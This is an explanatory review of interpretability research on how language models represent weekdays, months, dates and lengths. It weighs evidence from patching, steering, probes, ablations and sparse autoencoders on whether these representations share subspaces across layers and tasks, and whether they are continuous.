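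The errors still suggest that the model tends to fail at the conversion step, especially since patching recovered the correct sum from many of the month questions it got wrong. Errors also become more frequent as the sum grows. Llama answers 68 percent of month questions correctly when the sum is in the second cycle and 31 percent when it is in the third. Other mechanisms might also make more errors on larger sums, so the case for base-10 addition depends mainly on the interventions.

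### How widely does this sharing extend?

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and warn that the mechanism may not generalize to other models. All their calendar questions ask the model to count forwards, so they did not test "what month is four months before July?" or questions that ask for the number of months between two dates. A model might subtract with the same neurons, or it might count along the calendar in some other way.

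Other research suggests that the amount of sharing varies even when the task is always arithmetic. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared sums written in digits with the same sums in English, Spanish and Italian words. In each of 13 models, they selected the 1 percent of MLP neurons with the most influence on the answer in each format. They measured overlap between two formats as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For digits and English words, this averaged 0.145, so about a quarter of each set was shared. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

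Overlap was lower for Spanish (0.078) and Italian (0.069), and so was accuracy. Models that shared more neurons between digits and English also solved more of the English sums (correlation 0.75). So a model can have a working mechanism for addition and fail to use it when the same problem is written in another form. This might also help explain why Llama does worse on some rewordings of the calendar questions, such as one about a pregnant woman's due date, where it gets only 19 percent of the months right.

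A small core of neurons seems to be shared across several formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems, and found the highest overlap among the 50 to 100 most influential neurons in each layer. Less influential neurons were more specific to one format.

Neither paper measures subspaces, and the number of shared neurons can understate or overstate how much the subspaces overlap. Two different neurons can write to the same plane, and one neuron can belong to both sets but have a different function in each.

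### A countdown shared across tasks

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found another shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. It keeps track of how much of a text remains before a target length. They started with requests such as writing a ten-word sentence that ends in "telescope". By patching, they found that the model stores the target length at the token "-word" and last uses it there at layer 18. (That this is also layer 18 is a coincidence, since the larger model has 80 layers.)

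Three attention heads in that layer take information from the "-word" token while the model writes. One is most active early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly as the model approaches the target.

The model also infers target lengths that the prompt doesn't state. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that the next string will end at the same length. It stores this length in the activations at each string's closing mark. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced those activations with ones from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the new string would end at about the shorter length.

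To compare stated and inferred lengths, the team looked at the attention heads' keys. A key is a short vector that a head computes from each earlier token and uses to set how much attention it gives that token. All three heads use the same keys. For each length in one kind of prompt (requests for sentences, random strings or DNA sequences), the team found the length in another kind whose key was most similar. The matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

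This is direct evidence of a shared subspace in the part of the residual stream that the heads read. A key is a linear function of the activation (apart from some rescaling), so similar keys mean the activations agree along the directions the heads use. The activations may differ in every other direction without affecting the countdown. The scale can also vary between tasks, because a sentence's length in words differs from its length in characters. Like the shift of four for weekdays, a change of scale could make a length probe appear to fail on a new task even though the subspace is the same.

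The test compares keys but does not exchange them. Dunefsky and colleagues did not take the length stated in a request for a sentence and patch it into a prompt with strings, which would be equivalent to patching 14 into a question about months.

They did look for the countdown in ordinary text, by building probes from the heads' output in the sentence task and running them on 10,000 samples of text and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and tweets quoted in news articles, and also in haikus and the cells of text tables. They chose these examples by hand from the strongest responses, so the examples show a range of possible uses but not how common each one is.

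The keys lie on a curve ordered by target length. The heads' queries, the vectors they match against the keys, lie on a similar curve ordered by the current position in the text. The two curves line up so that the match is usually closest when the position equals the target. Researchers at Anthropic had found the same arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to decide when to break a line. As in any comparison between models, the two arrangements can only be similar in shape and role.

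## Does moving along the circle do the same thing at early and late layers?

In Llama-3.1-8B, moving an activation around the weekday circle changes the output smoothly at a late layer but in steps at an early one. At layer 28, each small movement from Monday towards Tuesday shifts some probability from one day to the other. At layer 2, the same movement changes the output little near Monday but rapidly between the two days. Gupta and colleagues ran both tests and concluded that the model has seven separate weekday states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous ring.

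### The case for a continuous circle

If the circle is continuous, points between two days should represent times such as late Monday. Engels and colleagues looked for such points using the phrases "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and their equivalents for the other days. They projected Mistral 7B's layer 30 activations into the plane for weekdays without these modifiers. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version closer to the next. Their earlier plots had shown only clusters of days at the corners of a heptagon. Engels and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these shifts.

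In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test the spaces between the days. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the geometry.

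To fit the curve, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points. They then drew a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, through every point. They used the angle in the first two principal components as the coordinate along the curve. A spline through seven points is continuous regardless of how the model behaves between them, so the fit alone can't show that the representation is continuous.

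They described the model's behaviour by eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists, p and q, is the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. A list with all the probability on Monday is 0.54 from one split evenly between Monday and Tuesday. The average outputs for the seven answers also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to its answer and much of the rest to the neighbouring days. The team fitted a second spline through these averages.

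Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 and 0.53. The 0.99 for weekdays is less impressive than it looks, because any two closed curves that pass through the seven days in the same order, at fairly even spacing, would give a high correlation.

For every ordered pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's point to the other's in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, words that aren't days sometimes received more probability than any single day. The outputs' total deviation from the behaviour curve was 0.34 for steering along the activation curve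 and 0.93 for steering in a straight line.

They then chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search found a path that bent towards the activation curve (an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line). This is good evidence that the activation curve matters at layer 28, because the search's only target was the outputs.

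In Goodfire's plain-language account of the research, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the team finds the match striking because the two geometries need not have aligned. But some alignment is to be expected this close to the output, because only a few layers remain after layer 28 and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, changes there pass fairly directly into the scores for the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and they leave intermediate steps of a computation to future work.

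### Steps at an early layer

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline at layer 2, at the weekday token. They used 20 everyday sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. They avoided questions because questions push the model to name a day, which might make its response look discrete. Weekdays receive 74 percent of the probability after Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, but only 2 percent after these sentences.

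To steer, they replaced the weekday token's activation a with

x = a + σ(u) − c

where c is the average activation for the sentence's own day and σ(u) is the point on the spline at position u. When u reaches another day, this adds the difference between the two days' averages. In between, it moves the activation along the curve and leaves the other differences between sentences alone.

Equal movements along the circle changed the output and the late-layer activations at the end of the sentence only a little near each day, but much more between days. When the team intervened at layer 2 and measured the effect at layers 3 to 31, this contrast grew with depth. The step-like pattern therefore develops within the network, and not only in the final conversion to probabilities.

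*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern without moving activations along a circle. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues gradually moved activations after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output stayed nearly constant over large regions and changed sharply at their boundaries. The boundaries sharpened as training progressed, and randomly initialized models had no such regions.

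Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the effect to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, using pairs of texts that differed only in the last token. When they held the MLP outputs constant during the movement, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, as more layers separated the intervention from the measurement.

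These results suggest that the weekday circle behaves differently at the two layers because of how many MLPs come after each. A point between Monday and Tuesday at layer 2 still passes through many MLPs, which together can push it towards one day or the other. After layer 28, few MLPs are left to do this.

A model may suppress small deviations because it stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap slightly, so each feature adds a little noise to the readings of others, and theory predicts that the model has to remove this noise while keeping the real signals. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six models by changing activations at an early layer and measuring the effect near the end. All six resisted small changes, and they resisted a change along a mixture of two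 likely feature directions, such as wealth and gender, somewhat more than one along either direction alone.

The difference was small. By the formula Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted, a change that mixes directions evenly has to be about 5 percent larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect. But random directions showed almost no such difference, which fits the idea that the model protects its features from noise. If so, later layers may treat a point slightly off Monday as Monday plus noise.

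### How sensitive is each point on the circle?

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a matrix J of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the ith number in the layer 28 activation changes when one changes the jth number in the layer 2 activation. A small change v at layer 2 therefore produces a change of about Jv at layer 28. The Jacobian's Frobenius norm is

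‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

The average squared effect of a small change of fixed length in a random direction is proportional to ‖J‖², so the norm measures sensitivity with all directions weighted equally.

The team computed the sensitivity at 56 angles around the circle and at 17 distances from the centre, up to 1.6 times the circle's radius. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The areas of low sensitivity also extended beyond the circle, forming the "spokes" of the paper's title. Models tend to be less sensitive around activations that real text produces than around artificial ones, so the minima suggest that only the regions around the seven days are natural to the model.

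The table shows the later activation's sensitivity to changes made between the days, divided by its sensitivity to changes made at the days.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Around the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the circle's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

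Only movement around the circle, which produces the steps, shows large differences. The differences in overall sensitivity are modest in Llama and Mistral and practically absent in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the points between the days are unnatural.

The pattern of seven peaks might have come only from the seven weekday names in the model's vocabulary, because steering around the circle changes their scores a great deal even where all seven are very unlikely to come next. Gupta and colleagues tested this by excluding the weekday tokens from the output probabilities. The overall signal shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained.

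They then examined the tokens one by one. Each weekday's score changed most near its own day, so it had one peak per turn of the circle. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no closer to the weekdays' vectors than random tokens' vectors were. The weekday names therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

### A different layer and a different token

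In the calendar questions, the interventions at layers 2 and 28 are also at different tokens, which complicates the comparison. The early one is at the weekday's own token, and the late one is at the last token, where the model forms its answer. For "two days after Monday", the circle at layer 2 represents Monday and the circle at layer 28 represents Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on these questions and again found steps at layer 2 and a smooth response at layer 28.

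The effect of the layer is hard to separate from that of the token, because no layer allows a fair comparison of the two positions. Steering at the weekday token stops working by layer 22. Steering at the last token never gives the intended answer before layer 18, and its success rate reaches 83 percent only at layer 31.

The argument that depth is the cause therefore depends on other results. In the everyday sentences, the contrast grew with depth even though the intervention stayed at the same token and layer. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim always intervened at the last token, and the steps still became sharper when they intervened at earlier layers.

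### Do the points between days stand for times?

Stepwise changes in the output don't prove that the gaps between days on the circle are meaningless, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for what the gaps might represent, starting with time of day. They gave Llama prompts like "It was {time} on {day}" and examined the activations at the weekday token. The first principal component mostly tracked the clock time, while the second and third contained the weekday circle. 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

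The remaining 0.2 percent did show the shifts that Engels and colleagues reported. Early times shifted a day towards the day before it and late times shifted it towards the day after, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The team then tested whether the model uses these shifts when it predicts a time. In 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the weekday token up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the circle were a continuous clock with each day's point at noon, halfway to the next day would be midnight, a difference of 12 hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

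An equally large change in a different direction had a much greater effect. This direction was the average difference between late and early times, with the part along the circle removed. Steering towards "early" moved the prediction by −1.8 hours, and towards "late" by +1.1 hours. A random direction moved it by less than 0.03 hours. The weekday token therefore carries information about time that the model uses, but that information is not in the position around the circle.

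### Or for uncertainty?

Points between days might instead represent doubt about which day is meant. This would fit the smooth steering at layer 28, where steering to a point between Monday and Tuesday splits the probability between the two days. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts about pairs of days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They varied how strongly the wording favoured one day and read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

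As the wording became more evenly balanced between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the direction of one of those days. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. The angle to the nearer day's direction hardly changed, from 0.19 of the gap between neighbouring days when the prompt left no doubt about the day to 0.22 when it was evenly balanced.

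The angle is the important measurement, because mixing two days would also move the activation inwards. On an evenly spaced circle, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday lies at 0.62 of the radius and points towards Tuesday, which was not in the prompt. The activations instead formed two groups, one near each named day. Averaging the two groups would have produced a point between them, falsely suggesting a continuous path.

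Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart, but for neighbouring days the two groups were too close to separate cleanly.

Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They increased the model's uncertainty by asking it to add up to 20 days, and grouped the activations at layer 70 by the size of the addition. Each group formed a circle, and the circles together formed a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles for the smaller additions still moved the output through the days in order, and the probabilities were more spread out in the groups with larger additions. In both experiments, uncertainty varied mainly in a direction other than around the circle.

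Neither experiment fully covers the case where the model's own prediction is split between two neighbouring answers. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that state a doubt, and tested a token where the model doesn't have to name a day. A direct test would use calendar questions where the model divides its probability between, for example, Thursday and Friday, and check where the last token's activation lies.

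### How strong is the case against a continuous ring?

The negative results on time and uncertainty fit what Gupta and colleagues found in web text, where the activations gathered around seven points once the team subtracted the shifts due to context. But the spaces between days could still have other meanings, and the team acknowledges limits to the sensitivity results. The curve is an interpolation, so the model might be more sensitive between the days because the spline follows the wrong path. Researchers also don't yet fully understand what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that real text produces.

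Weekdays also favour the discrete view because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing a continuously varying concept such as colour. This would be a useful control, since plateaus appear between many pairs of ordinary prompts. If steering from one shade of blue to another also produced plateaus, then plateaus alone would be weak evidence that a concept is discrete.

Even if the debate about continuity remains open, the difference between layers matters for whether they share a subspace. At layer 2, the model's later computation depends mostly on which day's region the activation is in. At layer 28, the exact position affects how the model divides its probability between days. Circles at two layers can therefore have the same shape, and might even lie in the same plane, but play different causal roles. Neither team measured the angles between the planes at the two layers,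 so their results don't show whether the subspace is shared.

The steps also affect how to interpret a successful patch. If later layers correct small errors in position, a patch at an early layer can work even when its plane is somewhat tilted or its points are slightly misplaced. The same error at a late layer would affect the output more directly, so success at an early layer is weaker evidence of exact alignment. Engels and colleagues recorded only the top-ranked day when they mapped radius and angle at layer 5, and a test of this kind can't distinguish steps from gradual change.

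### Whole numbers may be different

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the number helix is continuous by fitting a helix with a period of 100 to GPT-J's activations for numbers below 100, leaving out those ending in 3. When they projected the omitted numbers into the fitted space, each landed roughly where it should. For example, 93 was between 89 and 95. They took this as evidence that the shape is truly continuous.

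The formula predicts the positions of numbers it wasn't fitted to, but all of them are whole numbers that the model represents. The result doesn't show what a point between 3 and 4 would mean.

Numbers may still behave more continuously than weekdays because they are much closer together on the circle with period 100. Neighbouring numbers there are 3.6 degrees apart, compared with about 51 degrees for weekdays, so there may be no room for a separate plateau around each number. On the circle for the last digit, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so steps seem more likely. Steering along each circle separately at an early layer, and measuring the sensitivity as Gupta and colleagues did, would show whether both kinds of response occur in the same helix.

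## Can a probe read a date and miss the subspace the model uses?

A probe can read a date almost perfectly from directions that the model doesn't need. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, removed a date probe's plane from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and the model still counted the days between two dates about as well as before. When they removed a different subspace at the same layer, the model got every question wrong. The two subspaces were no closer together than random ones. This result is a good reason not to rely on probes alone when comparing layers, but it is weaker evidence about where the model works with dates, because the team chose the second subspace for how much removing it hurts performance.

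### One layer, two subspaces

Fadnavis and colleagues tested two Gemma and two Qwen models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to say how many days lie between two dates, such as 15 March and 22 June (the answer is 99).

A circular probe was fitted to 3,650 prompts, ten for each day of the year, and the layer where it worked best was selected. In Gemma 2 2B this was layer 1, where the probe explained about 98 percent of the variance in the date's position on the circle.

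They call their method for finding the second subspace distributed alignment search (DAS), but instead of swapping values between two prompts, their version deletes a subspace:

x* = x − UᵀUx

The rows of U are k perpendicular unit vectors, and training adjusts them to make the correct answer as improbable as possible. (The main text gives the goal the other way round, but the appendix and the results fit only this one.) To keep the two methods apart, it helps to call the result an ablation subspace. With k = 4, deleting it had these effects:

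| Model | Layer | Correct answers, unchanged | Ablation subspace deleted | Random subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0 | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

Deleting the probe's plane in Gemma 2 2B lowered performance by only 0.6 points. The mean principal angle between the probe's subspace and the ablation subspace, which the team calls the readout-mediator angle, was 87.9 degrees, close to the angle of about 87.6 degrees expected between random subspaces of the same size. Probes for the month or the season gave similar angles, as did nonlinear probes. The paper reports the angle only for the two smaller models.

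### Does a right angle mean the model ignores the date plane?

Fadnavis and colleagues explain the angle by what each method optimises. For a single direction, the best probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and c is their covariance with the date. The most damaging direction is approximately the leading eigenvector of

G = E[g gᵀ]

where g is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activation. The probe depends on how the activations vary, the ablation on what the output is sensitive to, and the team sees no reason for the two to coincide.

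A model that uses the date must be sensitive to some direction along which dates differ, but a probe's direction can still be perpendicular to it if the model encodes the date along more than one direction. Suppose the date is encoded equally strongly along two perpendicular axes, and the first also contains a lot of unrelated variation. A probe will rely mainly on the second axis, even if the model reads only the first. Deleting the second axis would then leave the model's answers unchanged.

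In Gemma, the probe may have read the date but missed the subspace the model uses. Deleting four dimensions chosen by the probe removed 3 percent of the activation's length, less than the 4 percent for a random subspace, so most of what distinguishes the dates probably stayed. The team also tried LEACE, which is designed to erase all linear information about a chosen quantity, and accuracy didn't fall. But months also have circles that repeat every six and every four months, and together these identify the month without the yearly circle.

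Deleting a plane tests whether it is necessary, while Engels and colleagues' weekday interventions tested whether one is sufficient. A plane can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has another copy of the same information.

Probes do not always miss what the model uses. Probes trained on addition steered calendar answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Fadnavis and colleagues also found angles near 90 degrees for single-digit addition, but they used only 25 prompts and measured at layer 2, long before a model would normally form the sum.

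### From calendar position to duration

To explain the gap, Fadnavis and colleagues proposed a circuit in which attention heads take steps of one or two months and MLPs then turn dates into durations. For each head, they computed how strongly the query for one day of the year matches the key for another, then averaged the results over all pairs of days with the same separation. In 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 208 heads, one separation stood out strongly. These separations clustered around 30 and 61 days, as they did in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Steps of these sizes could cover most of a longer interval, leaving a small correction for months of different lengths.

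Deleting the ten strongest heads together lowered accuracy by 17 points, so some of them matter. But a head could produce both clusters of gaps simply by matching "15" with "15", because the same day number recurs after an average of 30.4 days and again after an average of 60.8. The strength of a head's preferred gap was also almost unrelated to a separate estimate of its influence on the answer (a rank correlation of 0.035). The paper is also inconsistent about where these heads are, because one appendix reports none after layer 15 while another includes heads from layers 20 to 25 in the top ten.

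The evidence for the second stage comes from layers 18 to 25. The share of a layer's output that falls in the probe's plane peaked at layer 19, at 4.3 times chance, and the share in the ablation subspace at layer 20, at 3.2 times chance. The team interprets this as a change from "when" to "how long". But both shares are below 1 percent of the output, and each prompt used for this measurement named a single day, so there was no duration to compute. The calculation also assumes that the ablation subspace from layer 1 still means the same thing at least 17 layers later.

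In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features, the 100 features closest to the probe's plane and the 100 closest to the ablation subspace had none in common. Two random sets of that size would share only 0.6 features on average, so the lack of overlap adds little to the evidence from the angle. The text that activates the features is more informative. One feature near the probe's plane fires on phrases such as "month of October", while those near the ablation subspace at layer 1 fire mostly on "is" and other forms of "to be". A feature for lengths of time appears near the ablation subspace only at layer 24.

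### What did the deletion destroy?

The features for "is" suggest that the ablation subspace may hold something besides the dates that Gemma needs to answer the prompt. A model that had lost only the dates should still guess a number of days, but after the ablation Gemma never began its answer with a whole number. Its loss on the correct answer rose by about 69 nats, making that answer about 10³⁰ times less probable. By comparison, picking uniformly at random from Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.5 nats.

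Deletion can disrupt later layers without removing any information about dates. It sets the activation to zero along the chosen directions, and if the activation normally has a large constant value there, zero may be far outside the range that later layers can handle. Replacing the value with its average would avoid this problem.

The damage was not general, since Gemma still answered all 80 simple additions and all 80 counting questions correctly. But ablating a subspace trained on one family of duration questions lowered accuracy by 36 points on that family and by 9 on another, from 17.5 to 8.5 percent, so some of the effect may depend on the wording.

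Two other results suggest that the ablation subspace is not the only place where the model uses dates. Deleting the four leading principal components lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, although they were nearly perpendicular to the ablation subspace. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, deleting a 12-dimensional subspace trained in the same way lowered accuracy by 35 points, although it did not contain the four-dimensional one. The average cosine between the two was 0.45, well above chance but far below the 1 that containment would give.

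Fadnavis and colleagues don't report swapping one date's coordinates for another's within a model and checking whether the answer changes to the new duration. They leave to future work the related test of pushing activations along the subspace by controlled amounts and measuring the error in the answer.

### Probes that agree, and probes that don't

The deletion result shows that Gemma may not depend on the directions a probe uses, even at the layer where the probe works best. Probes trained on two layers can therefore find the same subspace even if the model does not use it.

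Date probes may not even be detecting something the model has learned. In Pythia 1.4B before any training, the date probe already explained 95.6 percent of the variance. Month information alone is enough for a score this high, since predicting the middle of the correct month every time would explain about 97.7 percent. A probe can read the month from an untrained network because each month's name has a different random vector. Clear circular structure emerged only during training.

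Probes can also differ between layers even if the date stays in the same plane. Fadnavis and colleagues compared the plane of the layer 1 probe with those of probes at Gemma's other layers. The squared cosine was always below 0.16, with a median of 0.003, equivalent to an angle of about 87 degrees. The date plane may change almost completely between layers, but a change in unrelated variation could also produce this result. In the example with two axes, the probe would switch axes if the unrelated variation moved from the first to the second, even if the date stayed in place. Applying the layer 1 probe to the other layers, or comparing the planes that contain the average activations for each date, would help show whether the date itself moved.

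### When a successful patch misleads

Ordinary DAS avoids the main problem with deletion, because damage alone can't produce the specific new answer that a swap is meant to give. It has a problem of its own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate with a tiny network. The network turns its input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

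output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, which reaches it through h₃. If we run the network on 3 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two axes, the hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3) and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. The patch produces exactly the output for 5, although its direction is perpendicular to the one the network normally uses. The patched direction combines h₁, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but normally stays at zero.

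Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about two people, one of them named twice, the model predicts the other name. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction among the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP, and patching along it closed 47 percent of the gap between the two names' logits. Patching the whole MLP layer didn't close the gap. When the team removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5 percent.

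An MLP has many such ineffective directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and DAS found a direction there that they could tie to the model's normal computation. This is reassuring for Feucht and colleagues' results, which come from the residual stream. But a date that remains in the residual stream after the model last uses it would also vary with the input and have no effect, so DAS could combine it with a dormant direction in the same way.

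More flexible versions of DAS are riskier because they can credit the network with computation done by the function that maps its activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) replaces the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary invertible function and proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm. Roughly speaking, if each input has its own activation, a powerful enough function can identify the input, compute the algorithm's output, and select an activation that produces it. In the paper's experiments, such functions scored 100 percent on the two-names task with randomly initialised language models.

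Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if the map has to be linear, and a linear map is enough to compare circles between layers. The restriction matters for that comparison because, in one of their tasks, the first layer was easier to match than later ones with ordinary DAS, but not with more powerful maps.

### Do two sparse autoencoders divide a circle in the same way?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* shows that the plane one gets from an SAE depends partly on the SAE, even though SAEs seem to avoid both objections by not needing a labelled date or a chosen task. The paper examines five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ideally, a few features would span the subspace of a curved shape and all be active at every point on it. Alternatively, each feature could cover one stretch of the shape. The trained SAEs fell between the two, spreading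 each shape over more features than it has dimensions, and these features had overlapping and partly redundant roles. The paper calls this dilution.

Some types of SAE divided the space around the weekdays by angle, and others divided it with straight boundaries. The paper also argues that repeated training runs can yield different but equally valid sets of features for the same shape.

If a researcher finds a weekday plane with one SAE at layer 8 and another with a second SAE at layer 16, a large angle between the planes could mean that the circle moved, or only that the SAEs divided it differently. The choice of method for grouping features adds more uncertainty. With three features each for days, colours and temperature, grouping by which features are active together recovered the three groups, but grouping by similarity of direction did not. Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays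 by similarity of direction, so that method can work, but it may leave out part of a circle.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the result at layers 6 to 10 of Mistral, because that experiment used one SAE's plane at all five layers. A comparison between SAEs needs a baseline, such as the angle between weekday planes from two SAEs trained separately on the same layer.

### Tests that would meet these objections

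A convincing test would start with a swap whose exact expected result is known. If the question asks for the number of days from 15 March to 22 June, replacing June's coordinates in the subspace with July's should change the answer from 99 to 129. The researcher would learn the subspace from some wordings of the question and test it on others.

The researcher could then rule out a dormant pathway by splitting the subspace into two parts, the directions along which real activations vary with the date and the remaining directions, and patching only the first part. If the model normally uses the subspace, this should change the answers nearly as much as patching the whole subspace. Replacing the first part's coordinates with their average over all dates should turn the answers into guesses that are still numbers of days, unless the model has another copy of the date.

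The next step is to do swaps at the later layer using the unchanged subspace from the earlier layer, and compare the results with those from a subspace learned at the later layer. Projecting each date's average activation into the shared subspace would show how much of the circle that subspace contains. This check is needed because two layers could share a causal subspace that has little to do with the circle.

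*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year? (2026)* provides an example of controls to follow. It used DAS to find a direction that influences whether a model writes about a year in the past or future tense. As controls, it tested a random direction, repeated the training on a randomly initialised model, and replaced the values along the learned direction with values from unrelated words. The last control mostly scored 0 percent and peaked at 46 percent at some layers, still below chance.

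The choice of baseline can also change how large an overlap appears. In *Beyond the Readout*, a DAS subspace for addition overlapped the directions that distinguish digits in the output 42 times as much as a fully random subspace would. Random subspaces drawn from the leading principal components overlapped those directions 24 times as much as a fully random subspace would.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the fit at a single layer to see how much the result varies between runs. Five runs of Fadnavis and colleagues' method at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B gave four-dimensional subspaces 12 to 34 degrees apart, so an angle in that range between two layers would not be evidence that the subspace had moved.
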